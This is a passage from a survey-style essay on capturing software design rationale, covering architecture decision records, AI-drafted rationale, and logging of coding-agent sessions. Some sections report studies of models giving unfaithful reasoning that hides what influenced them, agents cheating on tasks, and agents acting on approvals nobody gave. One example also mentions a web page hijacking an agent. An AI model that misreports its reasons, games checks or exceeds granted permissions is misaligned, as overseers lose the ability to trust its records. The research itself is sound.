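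*Context Matters* (2026) takes the small collections as a sign that many projects abandoned ADRs after a pilot phase, and gives this as a reason to have language models draft them. The count does not establish this, because a project with three records may instead be new, or so small that it has made only three decisions worth recording. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to list the important decisions each project made after its last ADR and check whether they went unrecorded.

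Whether ADR use is "low" also depends on the comparison. GitHub contains many student exercises, abandoned experiments and personal scripts whose owners have no reason to write an ADR. A fairer measure would be the share of long-lived projects with several developers that keep ADRs, which is presumably higher. However, the search may have overcounted by including projects that wrote one ADR while following a tutorial.

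*Architecture Decision Records* (Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) examined 921 repositories, apparently the same ones used in earlier ADR studies. It therefore gives more detail about known adopters but cannot confirm or update the adoption figures. The repositories contained 5,800 records, a little over six each on average. The researchers found mostly small correlations between features of the records, such as their length and how often people updated them, and measures of project quality, including code smells (patterns in code that often indicate poor design) and the time taken to resolve reported problems.

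This is weak evidence against ADRs. Teams may write more of them because their project is in trouble, which would hide any benefit, and an ADR that explains the choice of a database has no obvious effect on how tidy the code is. A more useful measure for a safety reviewer would be whether someone outside the team could find out from the files what the team had assumed, which neither code smells nor resolution times measure.

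### Records first filed as accepted

A team can file an ADR as *proposed*, discuss it, and change its status to *accepted* once people agree. Santana Junior and colleagues found that about 3,674 of the 5,800 records (63%) were already marked "accepted" or the equivalent when they entered the repository. In their view, these records bypassed the deliberation ADRs exist to capture.

The status shows that by the time somebody added the file, the team regarded the matter as settled, or at least the author did. It is poor evidence of when the reasoning took place. Three quite different histories could produce the same first version of the support agent's record:

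- The team argued over the network rules on the morning of 3 March, and its lead wrote up the decision that afternoon.
- An engineer drafted the record as part of a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code. She wrote "accepted" from the start because the file would take effect only if they approved it.
- The agent had been running since the previous autumn, and somebody wrote the record in March because an auditor was coming.

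The first two are contemporaneous records, or near enough. The third is reconstructed rationale, and nothing in its status field would give it away.

Squashing pull requests can add to the confusion. Many teams do this when they approve a pull request, combining its intermediate versions into a single change in the main history. A record that began as "proposed" and was revised for a week would then first appear in that history as already accepted. The discussion would remain in the pull request's comments, which someone reading the history might not check.

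ComplianceAsCode's *Introduction of Architecture Decisions Records* explains why the project was adopting architecture decision records (ADRs). It says that the project had previously settled architectural changes in pull requests, issues, online discussions and meetings, and that this made significant changes and their context hard to track. An investigator could still recover dated arguments from the first three, but would depend on somebody's notes or memory for the meetings.

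An auditor can check when a team reasoned about a decision by comparing the ADR with other dated material. If the ADR is months newer than the code or configuration it describes, it is probably a reconstruction. If the author changed the ADR in response to objections in a pull request, at least some of the reasoning came before acceptance. GitHub's log of when the pull request opened is better evidence than the date typed in the ADR, which proves little by itself, or the commit date, which normally comes from the author's own computer.

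A status of "proposed" calls for the same caution, because a team can file a proposal for a decision its manager has already made and accept it an hour later without discussion. So it doesn't follow that 63% of the records are useless as evidence or that the other 37% captured a real debate.

### Whether capture failed

The pessimists are largely right about formal argument maps in software. When twenty of the designers in the survey by Tang and colleagues described their tools and methods for recording rationale, they named word processors, spreadsheets, diagramming programs and company templates. None of them used gIBIS or anything like it.

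Sutcliffe and Ryan saw a similar rejection at one company. They taught QOC to about twelve of its software designers and gave them 15 minutes to work on a safety device for a gas jet. Almost a third of what the designers said concerned the notation itself, such as whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. The designers rated QOC 5 out of 7 for ease of learning but only 3 for usefulness in their own field. Eight months later, none of the seven who gave further feedback had used it or expected to.

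That trial was short, and the company's managers had not encouraged anyone to continue. Five of the seven blamed a lack of opportunity, since most of their work was adding features to existing software. Nearly all of them used other design methods, so a general dislike of method doesn't explain the result. The Rolls-Royce engineers who kept making maps did so because management had ordered it, and they had to write a report anyway.

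Short written records have caught on better than IBIS maps. Most of the designers in the 2005 survey said they documented at least some kinds of reasons, and ADRs have spread for more than a decade without companies selling them or researchers on hand to support their use. The small number of people who draw IBIS maps doesn't show that rationale capture has failed, because these maps are its most demanding form.

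It is unknown how widely companies use short decision records internally. The GitHub counts cover only public repositories, and *A Study on the Software Architecture Documentation Practices and Maturity* (Muszynski, Lugtigheid and colleagues, 2022) points out that open-source projects often operate differently from proprietary ones. Software Improvement Group's *Using architecture decision records to guide your architecture choice* reports that its own developers use ADRs and find them effective, but a firm that had tried ADRs and stopped would be less likely to publish an article about it. Private teams could record more than volunteers do, particularly where a regulator requires it, or less, because colleagues can ask each other directly. Most companies that deploy AI agents keep their designs private, so they are in the group for which the GitHub counts are least informative.

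The evidence on what the records contain gives the pessimists a better case. Designers report that they often record constraints and assumptions, but much less often record their doubts or the options they rejected, which a safety reviewer has most reason to look for. Many decisions are also too small for an ADR. *Lore* contrasts the choice of a database, which teams may well record, with the far more numerous choices within the code, such as how a function handles errors, which teams most commonly lose. An agent's tool access can change through one of these smaller choices. A programmer who needs the support agent to correct a misspelt address could replace its read-only credential with a read-write one by editing a single line of configuration, and might not consider this an architectural decision.

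## Experiments on AI-written rationale

In the survey by Tang and colleagues, designers most often named a lack of time or budget as the obstacle to recording their reasons. A language model removes that obstacle because it can write a page of reasons for a one-line configuration change in seconds. Researchers have tested how good such reasons are, mostly by comparing them with reasons people wrote.

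These experiments usually report two scores, precision and recall. Suppose that experts gave four reasons for a decision and a model gives ten, of which three match the experts'. Precision is the share of the model's reasons that match, 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30. Recall is the share of the experts' reasons that the model found, 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The other seven reasons lower the precision score, but they may still be sensible points that the experts didn't mention.

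### Reasons for a decision somebody has already made

*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 100 architecture problems from public discussions among programmers, half on Stack Overflow and half on GitHub. Each problem came with the decision that resolved it and the reasons people had given for that decision. The researchers gave the models the problem and the decision, and asked for the rationale.

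The experiment used three methods. The first was a plain request. The second was an instruction to work through the advantages, disadvantages and trade-off, in that order. The third divided the job among five cooperating agents, including one that searched the web and one that reviewed the analysis. The table gives averages over the five models.

| | Plain request | Step-by-step prompt | Five agents |
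|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Reasons per decision | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Not given by the experts, but helpful | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Of uncertain correctness | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Misleading | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The experts gave just under two reasons per decision, so precision was bound to be low. The percentages are shares of everything the models wrote. Of the reasons the experts had not given, about nine in ten counted as helpful.

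Misleading reasons were rare, but the plain request produced about 14 of them per 100 decisions. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote that running parts of a program as separate processes would use resources more efficiently, but left out the overhead of passing data between them. Given the step-by-step prompt, which asked for disadvantages, the same model mentioned that overhead. Without such a prompt, only 16% of the answers discussed any weakness in the decision. Human designers also told Tang and colleagues that they recorded weaknesses less often than any other kind of reason.

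The models were worst at giving reasons that came from experience with the project. When developers chose Debian as the operating system for a software package, they considered the time they would lose in moving from other versions of Linux. The models typically gave no such arguments because the prompt did not contain them.

All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. *Assistants, Not Architects* (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, on a related task by comparing its specifications for 11 applications and five hardware systems with a human expert's. The two sets were almost identical for data-centre hardware but differed substantially for software that manages microservices (small programs that together make up a larger one). On average, the model added about one correct property the expert had left out and missed two constraints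 the expert knew about. It also stated some errors confidently.

Zhou and colleagues gave the model a decision and asked it to justify that decision. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes on this task, but a fluent model could probably justify the opposite decision as well.

*Context Matters* went further and had four models write a whole ADR from its title, with varying numbers of the project's earlier records to read. It used more than 4,500 records from 750 repositories, in the order they were written. The last three to five records worked about as well as the full history. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a score for word overlap with the human version rose from 0.26 with the title alone to 0.36 with the last three records. The average draft also shrank from 1,123 tokens (words or parts of words) to 680, closer to the human average of 527.

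Context made more difference than model size. Gemma 3, which is small enough to run on a company's own machines, was given five earlier records and produced text closer in meaning to the human records than Gemini did with none. Some of the gain may come from copying a project's template and vocabulary. *Context Matters* acknowledges that its scores measure similarity to the human records, which may be incomplete.

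One title was similar to "Use Jest as the testing framework", which states the decision but gives no reasons. The reasons in the model's draft are therefore typical of such projects, and may not be the reasons this project's developers had.

### Good reasons and actual reasons

Suppose the retailer's team had kept no record, and in June somebody asked a model why the support agent has a read-only credential. The answer might be that the credential simplifies audits, protects the database from accidental changes, and limits the damage if a customer tricks the agent. All three are good reasons, but the team had only the last in mind. An engineer deciding whether to keep the credential could still use all three, but the first two would mislead an investigator who wanted to know what the team had considered.

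Zhou and colleagues counted a reason as helpful if it was correct and contributed to the decision, whether or not anybody had held it, so their scoring does not distinguish good reasons from the reasons people actually had. Even a match with the experts' reasons is weaker evidence than it seems of why a decision was made. On Stack Overflow, those reasons came from whoever wrote an accepted or popular answer, and the person who asked may have followed the advice for other reasons, or not followed it.

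A model's extra reasons are most useful before the decision. If the retailer's team had asked the model for objections on 2 March, it might have read that replies in the chat window could leak other customers' orders. If the team had then changed the design because of that objection, the objection would have been one of the team's actual reasons. Adding it to the rationale in June would show only what the team could have thought of.

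Long before language models, *A rational design process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) defended documentation that deliberately departs from the history of a design. Parnas and Clements argued that nobody can systematically derive a real product from a precise statement of requirements, but that designers should produce documents that make it look as if they had. The conference version compares the ideal process with a published proof, in which theorems follow from axioms. Mathematicians rarely find a proof in the order they print it, and their readers don't feel deceived. A lecture slide about the paper, *Faking It*, summarizes the advice as pretending to have been rational, which helps during both development and maintenance.

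They were right about maintenance. In the experiment by Bratthall and colleagues, the document that helped participants change one of the two systems was itself a reconstruction, and an account of the designers' false starts would probably only have slowed the participants down.

The defence fails when the reader wants to establish what people knew. Suppose the retailer's team first gave the sandbox open access to the internet, saw a hostile web page take control of the agent in a test, and then closed the network. A tidied record would present the closed network as following from the threat model. This would correctly explain the design but omit that the team had seen an attack succeed. An investigator would want to know this, because a team with that experience had more reason to check A3, the untested assumption that no internal service forwards traffic to the internet.

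A team can keep both the notes and the tidy document, provided that the tidy one has its own date and doesn't replace the notes. The tidy one takes less work to produce than it did in 1986. People who knew the design used to spend hours faking a rational process, while the models in *Context Matters* did it from a title.

### Drafting records from meetings

A meeting transcript gives the model a record of what people said. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) presents a tool that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn transcripts into draft ADRs. The tool translates the transcript into English if necessary, lists the decisions it finds, and critiques and revises the list. It then looks up related material and writes up each decision in Nygard's format.

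They tried it on five meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers starting a health project. Four senior architects read the transcripts and listed 23 decisions. The tool's 17 records covered about 18 of these, a recall of roughly 0.78. In two of the meetings, the tool also found decisions that the transcript supported but the expert had missed.

Fifteen participants in the meetings made 55 ratings of individual records. They agreed with the decision in 52 cases and found the record clear and complete in 51. They had worked on the projects, so they could fill in from memory whatever a draft left unclear. Like this trial, evaluations of models on architecture work are often small, according to a review cited in *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026).

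The tool made its most instructive error in a draft for a team designing an online shooting game. It wrote that the network had to support "500 concurrent connections and 5000+ Daily Active Users", but nobody had mentioned either figure in the meeting. Da Silva and Gama traced both to another project's ADR about a discovery protocol. The tool searches a library of ADRs from open-source projects, collected by Buchgeher and colleagues, for passages on similar subjects. It had found a passage about networks and copied its numbers into the context section of the game's record.

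The tool's own review could not catch this because it runs before the library search. The only check after the search was a human reader, who would have had to notice that a plausible number in a well-written paragraph had no source in the meeting. Another draft claimed "93% industry adoption", which was also not in the transcript.

A made-up capacity figure in a maintenance document may lead somebody to buy too many servers. It does more harm as evidence, because it looks like a design assumption. If the game collapsed under 700 connections, an investigator would conclude that the team had designed for 500 and let the load exceed it, when the team had never set a limit. A tool could damage the support agent's record in the same way if it searched the retailer's older records for similar wording, found that a different sandbox had passed a penetration test, and entered that as evidence for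 A3 in place of "None".

Da Silva and Gama see some value in this kind of search when the library holds a project's own earlier records, since it could remind a team of old constraints. That is a good reason to show the team the passages, but not to merge them into an account of the meeting.

The tool also recorded tentative ideas as decisions. One participant objected that a Python script in the draft had been only a possibility. In another team's record, the tool listed Lambda, Amazon's service for running code without managing a server, as a rejected option, which overstated the discussion. A safety reviewer may assign responsibility for an untested assumption differently depending on whether someone said "the network team could test that" or "the network team will test that."

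Da Silva and Gama describe the output as drafts for people to review, and expect reviewing to take less effort than writing. It probably does, but their tool's records were also wordier than those from a single prompt, and the false figures appeared in the extra text. Some of the work moves to the reader, as Horner and Atwood had warned. Review would be easier if each sentence linked to the transcript passage that supports it, and sentences without one were labelled as the tool's additions. People who attended the meeting could then correct the draft within a day or two, which would make it close to a contemporaneous record.

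### Recovering reasons from code changes

Most software changes are made without a meeting to discuss them. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the rationale a reader could recover from what programmers write in the course of their work. They gathered the messages, problem reports, reviews and code comments connected with 63 commits (recorded sets of code changes) from five widely used Java projects. Two people then read more than 2,600 sentences and marked which ones gave a reason and what kind of reason it was.

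The researchers found a written goal for 61 of the 63 commits, a written explanation of why the change was needed for only 34, and a rejected alternative for nine. They also looked for recorded constraints on the changes and found none. In the survey by Tang and colleagues, most designers said they often recorded constraints. The two findings may be compatible, since the survey was about architecture and these commits changed at most 206 lines.

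Sun and colleagues then built a tool, Argus, that finds the sentences containing reasons and summarises them. They developed it on 13 of the commits and tested it on the other 50, using o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Precision is the share of the sentences Argus picked that gave a reason of that kind, and recall is the share of all such sentences that it picked.

| Kind of reason | Commits with it on record, of 63 | Precision | Recall |
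|---|---|---|---|
| What the change should achieve | 61 | 77% | 95% |
| Why it was needed | 34 | 39% | 91% |
| Rejected alternatives | 9 | 15% | 80% |

Across all three kinds, the tool found 93% of the correct sentences (recall), but only 51% of the sentences it picked were correct (precision). It did worst on rejected alternatives, where it picked eight of the ten correct sentences but also 44 wrong ones. These mistakes carried through to the summaries. In nine of the 14 commits on which the researchers scored its account of alternatives, the tool described alternatives when none were on record.

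The tool mistakenly classed one proposal that the Spring Boot team had adopted as an alternative the team had not used. A developer had introduced the proposal with the words "Another option would be". A programmer comparing the summary with the code would soon notice the mistake, but an investigator might not have the code as it stood at the time, and could report that the team had considered and rejected the proposal.

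With the same instructions, newer models had lower precision, at 42% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Gemini 3 Flash. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may read reasons into sentences that only describe the code. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because they had refined the instructions on o4-mini. Rewriting the instructions for GPT-5.2 raised its precision to 52%, about the same as o4-mini's, with slightly lower recall.

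Twelve Java programmers who tried the summaries on unfamiliar changes found them useful. They could check a doubtful reason against the code, and a spurious alternative caused them little trouble. For an audit, such a tool would be more valuable if it returned "no reason on record" when there was none. Nearly half of these commits had no recorded reason why the change was needed.

### Checking code against recorded decisions

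A model can check whether code still follows a decision without knowing why anyone made it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* tested this on 980 architectural decision records (ADRs) from 109 projects, which contained 1,317 decisions in force. One model read each decision with the five most relevant excerpts of source code and judged that the code complied, that it didn't, or that compliance couldn't be determined from code. Three other models checked its answers.

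People then examined a sample of 305 decisions by hand. The four models were right in 83% to 91% of them. The best one found 88% of the violations, and 93% of the violations it reported were real. These models were small (7.6 to 14.8 billion parameters), so larger ones would probably do better.

The results were worse for decisions of the kind that control an agent's tool access. The researchers analysed 92 model errors, and 39 concerned infrastructure or deployment, such as cloud settings and the containers that programs run in. The best model also recognised only 69% of the decisions that source code could not settle, and gave verdicts on the rest without a basis for them.

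If a programmer edited the support agent's configuration to give it a read-write credential, a checker that reads the configuration could compare it with the ADR and raise an alarm the same day. But the checker in this study received only source code and was told to report non-compliance when it found no trace of a decision, so it might have reported a violation both before and after the edit. For A1, the assumption that the database rejects writes, an attempted write to the live server would be better evidence than any reading of files.

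Such a checker also depends on an accurate record. If a drafting tool had listed 500 connections as a requirement in the game's ADR, the checker would have tested the code against a figure nobody had chosen.

### When a model makes the decision

Coding agents now make many design choices themselves, including which libraries to use and which permissions a program should have. An agent often writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. This contemporaneous record would be excellent evidence if it were faithful, meaning that it gave the actual reason for the choice.

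A common test is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the result. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers. Accuracy dropped by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers. In another case, a model received a hint that the answer was 4. Its reasoning included an intermediate value of 0.8, and an analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint to get this value.

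*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used six kinds of hint. When models used a hint, they disclosed it well under 20% of the time. Training that rewarded correct results increased disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length are more faithful than those without such training, though far from perfect.

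Planted hints are artificial, and a real design task may not contain anything like them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore looked for the problem in ordinary use by changing parts of a request to see whether the answer changed. It found many cases in which a model's reasoning gave the wrong cause, and others in which it omitted an important part of the decision. It also cites earlier work in which leading models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer.

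*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports one good argument against dismissing the reasoning altogether. Zaman and Srivastava think that a model may leave out a hint because limited computation makes its reasoning incomplete, not because the reasoning is false. An investigator could still rely on what an incomplete account contains, but would be no better off if the missing part decided the matter.

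The other argument is that the faithfulness of stated reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. It also cites evidence that models often continue reasoning long after they have reached an answer. An agent that works out over many steps how to divide a large system probably depends on what it writes down. Choosing between a read-only and a read-write credential is much easier, and a model could make that choice before writing anything. If so, the stated reasons are least reliable for the small choices about permissions that a safety reviewer most needs to understand.

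If the same model is still available, an investigator can test its stated reason for a decision by running the task again under different conditions. Suppose that a coding agent gave the support agent a read-write credential and wrote in its reasoning that this would make refunds easier to add later. The investigator notices that an example file in the repository also used a read-write credential, so she runs the task 20 times with the file in place and 20 times without it. If the agent chooses read-write 18 times with the file and twice without, the file had a strong influence that was missing from the stated reason. This would not prove what happened in the original run, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. She could not run the same experiment on a human designer, who would remember the earlier decisions.

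## Records kept of coding agents at work

A programmer who asks a coding agent to edit a configuration file has to type at least part of what she wants, whereas she could edit the file by hand without telling anyone why. The software around the model then logs her request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the attempts that failed. Much of the raw material for design rationale therefore exists as text before anyone decides to record it.

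*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Some of those messages will contain a rejected option and the objection to it, which human designers often leave out of their records. Most teams lose this material when the session ends. Two proposals from 2026 aim to keep it, one by summarizing it in a few lines and the other by storing nearly the whole conversation.

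### Reasons in the commit message

Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes, attaches a message to every commit. These messages usually describe what changed, which the code already shows. Under *Lore*, a protocol that Ivan Stetsenko proposed in March 2026, the first line gives the reason for the change and a short paragraph gives the background. Below them come trailers, labelled lines that Git can already search. Stetsenko's example is a fix for users who lost their login during long operations. Some of its trailers, reworded, are:

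- Constraint: the login service cannot report whether a login is still valid.
- Rejected: logins that last 24 hours, because they break the security policy.
- Rejected: renewing logins on a timer, because of a race condition.
- Directive: do not narrow the error handling without checking how the login service behaves.
- Not-tested: a login service that takes more than half a second to start.

The coding agent writes the message when it commits the change, while it can still draw on the discussion. Before editing the same file, another agent runs a command that lists the decisions in the file's history, so it should not propose 24-hour logins again. Another command lists constraints that may be out of date.

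The Not-tested line serves the same purpose as the word "None" beside A3 (the assumption that no internal service forwards traffic to the internet) in the support agent's record. The standard list has no trailer for assumptions, but teams can add their own. A commit message stays attached to the exact change it explains, whereas an ADR can become outdated as the code changes. However, nobody can correct the message without rewriting the project's history. The alternative is to put the correction in a new commit, but readers may not find both.

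Stetsenko accepts that people may approve poor messages without reading them and that the format makes a record easier to check but not more truthful. The case for Lore so far rests on argument. To test it, he suggests a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project, one with Lore and one without, and somebody counts how often agents propose approaches that the team has already rejected.

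### A session stored beside its commit

Guo (2026), in *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle*, proposes keeping the conversation itself. Guo's tool, Rekal, works in four steps:

1. A programmer commits some code, and a hook (a script that Git runs automatically) reads the agent session behind it.
2. The hook drops duplicate messages, removes secrets such as passwords, and disguises file paths.
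3. It adds the conversation, the tools used, the files touched and the output of commands to a ledger that only grows, together with the commit's identifier. It leaves out the code changes because Git already has them.
4. Colleagues receive the session only if the team merges the commit into the main code.

Guo's example concerns webhooks, which are automatic messages that one system sends to another when something happens. On Monday, an engineer and an agent are changing how their system resends failed messages. The engineer interrupts to say that retries at a fixed delay would flood the receiving system just as it recovered. The agent switches to exponential backoff with jitter, which lengthens the wait after each failure and varies it at random. The team merges the change without writing any documentation, and the hook stores the session with the interruption marked as a human correction.

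On Friday, someone asks whether retries should use a fixed delay. The tool searches the ledger, ranks Monday's interruption first and reads the five turns around it, about 1,500 tokens in all. Someone else asks why the team chose backoff instead of a delivery queue. No single message contains the answer, so the tool gathers the relevant turns, partly by searching for words such as "because" and "instead of", and a model writes an account that cites the turn and commit behind each claim. That account is reconstructed rationale, but an investigator could follow its citations back to what the engineer typed on Monday.

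Guo tested the tool on two collections of real sessions, with 15 questions for each. A model judged whether the retrieved material was enough to answer each question, giving 1 for yes and ½ for partly. On a production system of about 50,000 lines, the gather-and-write method scored 0.83 overall but only 0.50 on questions about reasons. A plain map of the code's structure, which contains no reasons, scored 1.00 on those questions. Apparently only three questions were about reasons, so the difference may be due to chance. Or the judge may have accepted a plausible explanation in place of the team's own, which the scoring used by Zhou and colleagues also allowed.

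The rule about merged commits keeps unreviewed work out of the shared ledger, but it also excludes sessions in which a team built something, found it unsafe and discarded it. If the support agent's team had tried giving the agent live access to couriers' websites and abandoned the attempt, the evidence for rejecting that option would have stayed on one engineer's computer.

### Observations, decisions and later explanations

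An investigator reading a session store has to separate what the software observed, the reasons people gave when they made a decision, and the reasons somebody supplied later, because all three can appear in similar prose. Suppose that on 9 June a coding agent gives the support agent a read-write credential. The log entry for that edit is an observation. The programmer had just asked for write access so that customers could correct their addresses, and that request is a decision record. If a model explains in July that write access prepares the system for refunds, and nobody mentioned refunds in June, the model has invented the reason.

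Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete log does not establish why a run failed. It cites a study in which Zhang and colleagues tested automatic methods on failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2%.

Some systems store observations and explanations separately. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this whenever a failed test leads a model to rewrite a piece of code. The tool copies the test's output into one table, without passing it through the model, and puts the model's explanation in another. An auditor who distrusts the explanation can still see the failure that prompted the change. The evaluation covered only 30 small programming tasks.

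*EPISTEME* (2026) proposes something similar for every command an agent runs. The software around the model runs a command only after the model has declared the command's purpose, then records what the command did. In tests on tasks that agents could pass only by cheating, this requirement exposed cheating. A declared purpose can be false, like any reason a model gives, but a reviewer can compare it with the recorded effect.

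### Decisions lost when an agent's history is shortened

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows that limit, the software compacts it by replacing the older part with something shorter, usually a summary written by the model. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, tested whether a decision survives compaction.

They started from a session in which one model played the user and another the programmer. The user complained that text copied from Pi, a coding agent, contained stray line breaks and spaces. The programming agent worked out that an add-on could intercept Pi's copy function, and decided in its reasoning to build one. Compaction happened before it wrote any of that code. Afterwards, it told the user that nothing could intercept the copy function, and built a workaround.

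Woolford and Suzuki froze the session just before compaction and resumed it many times, varying how the software shortened the history. They counted a run as keeping the decision if the code it committed intercepted Pi's copy function.

| How the software shortened the history | Runs that kept the decision |
|---|---|
| It did not | 15 of 15 |
| It kept all visible messages word for word, and the agent could look up the rest | 24 of 35 |
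| It kept a digest made by fixed rules, and the agent could search most of the rest | 12 of 35 |
| The model wrote a summary | 13 of 35 |

Woolford designed the most successful of the three shortening methods, but the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and scored the runs with models that were not told which method was used. When they repeated part of the experiment with another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, a version of Woolford's method that could not look up the agent's earlier reasoning kept the decision in 14 of 20 runs, while the model-written summary kept it in none of 20. All of these runs continued one session, so the rates may be quite different for other decisions.

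The false claims in the summaries are more worrying for an investigator. In the main experiment, 26 of the 35 model-written summaries stated flatly that an add-on could not intercept the copy function, although the agent had already concluded that it could. Some agents later said they had confirmed this false claim themselves. If a capture tool saved such a summary as the reason for the workaround, the record would be contemporaneous but wrong. Rekal gives compaction summaries extra weight when it ranks search results, so it could show the false reason first.

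Woolford and Suzuki cite research which found that in long sessions, instructions not to do something fade faster than instructions to do something. They also cite a finding that agents' own summaries sometimes include approvals that nobody gave, and that agents have acted on those approvals. A rule such as "never give the sandbox outbound access" could therefore disappear, or acquire an exception that no engineer agreed to.

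### Reasons for changing an agent's own instructions

Companies that make coding agents write many of their design decisions into the instructions and tool descriptions that accompany each request to the model. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents and captured the first request each release sent. For the four agents with public source code, they traced changes in the instructions and tool descriptions to 440 pull requests and 56 commits made without a pull request, then looked for written reasons for the changes.

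Developers recorded a reason for 444 of these 496 changes (90%). They explained the change to the instructions in 236 cases (48% of all the changes), and in the other 208 they explained only the accompanying code change, such as a new feature. They gave no reason for 38% of the commits made without a pull request, compared with 7% of the pull requests. Ordinary code review may therefore be a fairly good way to capture rationale, although developers may also skip review for changes that seem too small to explain.

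Only 13 of the 496 changes cited safety or security. Paixão and colleagues separately examined changes to the text on permissions and actions that are hard to undo. Of the 24 that came with a reason, two cited safety and 13 cited the model's behaviour. These categories can overlap, as in a fix meant to stop Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, from making changes when the user had only asked a question. The researchers classed the fix as model behaviour, but it also concerns what an agent may do without permission. A reviewer who searched the records for "safety" would probably miss it.

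Claude Code's source is private, so the researchers could see what changed but could not look for the reasons. One release replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single tool for finding tools, and a release the next day restored the descriptions. An outside auditor could establish that this happened but would have to ask Anthropic why.

### Adoption of session capture

The best adoption figure comes from SWE-chat. The owners of its 700 or so repositories had all installed Entire, an open-source tool that stores agent sessions on a separate branch of the repository and links them to commits. Entire's *Overview* says the tool captures session data including prompts, tool calls and intermediate attempts. The tool writes its permanent record when the developer commits (Scarlett, 2026, on the company's site). A session that ends with the developer deciding not to change the code may therefore leave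 no lasting record.

This figure is not enough to calculate the share of teams that capture sessions, because it excludes private repositories and there is no matching count of teams that use coding agents without such a tool. Baumann and colleagues describe the users as early adopters. The software consultancy Thoughtworks still lists the tool as one to assess, because its experience comes from a single internal team (*Entire CLI*, 2026).

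There are no adoption figures for shared record formats. *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposal from the company behind the Cursor coding tool, links lines of code to the model that wrote them and to the web address of the conversation. It has no field for reasons and does not specify where to keep the conversation, so a link could be useless by the time an auditor follows it. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is a draft format for recording whole sessions. Slides from a later meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, propose adding digital signatures and a way to remove personal data from a single entry. Both formats are still proposals.

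### What AI changes about the old barriers

The barrier to recording design rationale that AI has reduced most is effort. Designers in the early field trials had to stop and write, while a hook copies an agent's session automatically. Some of the saved effort goes into checking, because a person still has to read what an agent writes in a commit message if anyone is going to rely on it.

When a coding agent commits a change, it can do the sorting that designers had to do under QOC, but it may make mistakes, as the meeting tool did when it recorded tentative ideas as decisions. A team that also keeps the original session can check the agent's sorting. Jarmak recommends this arrangement for agents' memory in general, with an unaltered source record and a separate summary that people can rebuild.

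The effect on incentives is more mixed. Grudin's problem was that one person did the work and another got the benefit. A programmer who records a rejected option may now benefit within days, when her own agent doesn't suggest it again. Both *Lore* and Rekal depend on this incentive, which is better than what earlier tools could offer. But it favours recording whatever helps with the next programming task. The fixed-delay warning helps with that, while the admission that nobody has tested A3 mainly helps an auditor, so for safety Grudin's problem largely remains.

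Retrieval is better but still poor. In one collection of about 1,400 sessions, Guo scored each search by the position of the right session, giving 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. A word search of the raw logs averaged 0.005. The best version of Rekal averaged about 0.31, so it ranked the right session first in fewer than a third of searches. Better search would not have answered some of the questions in Karsenty's study, because the documents did not contain the answers.

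Developers who work with AI can still deliberately leave their reasons out of the record, and AI may make this problem worse. When Thoughtworks tried to introduce the tool Entire to more of its teams, some developers objected because anyone with access to the repository could read everything they had asked an agent. For those teams, Thoughtworks suggests a different tool that lets developers review their own sessions without sharing them. That may encourage frankness, but it would give an auditor nothing. The privacy controls that Horner and Atwood recommended had the same problem. Automatic capture makes it harder to leave out a single awkward remark, but a developer worried about blame can still turn the tool off or discuss the doubtful part by phone.

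Session logs are easier to maintain in one respect, because each records a particular day and nobody has to update it when the code changes. The assumptions in it still go out of date. If another team builds a service that forwards traffic to the internet, they will get no warning from an old log that the support agent's design depends on there being no such service. Developers don't seem to revise agents' plans much either. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files in public repositories and found that developers had revised only seven of them across several commits. Many of the others may have been no longer needed, but a later reader can't easily tell those from neglected ones.

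### New costs

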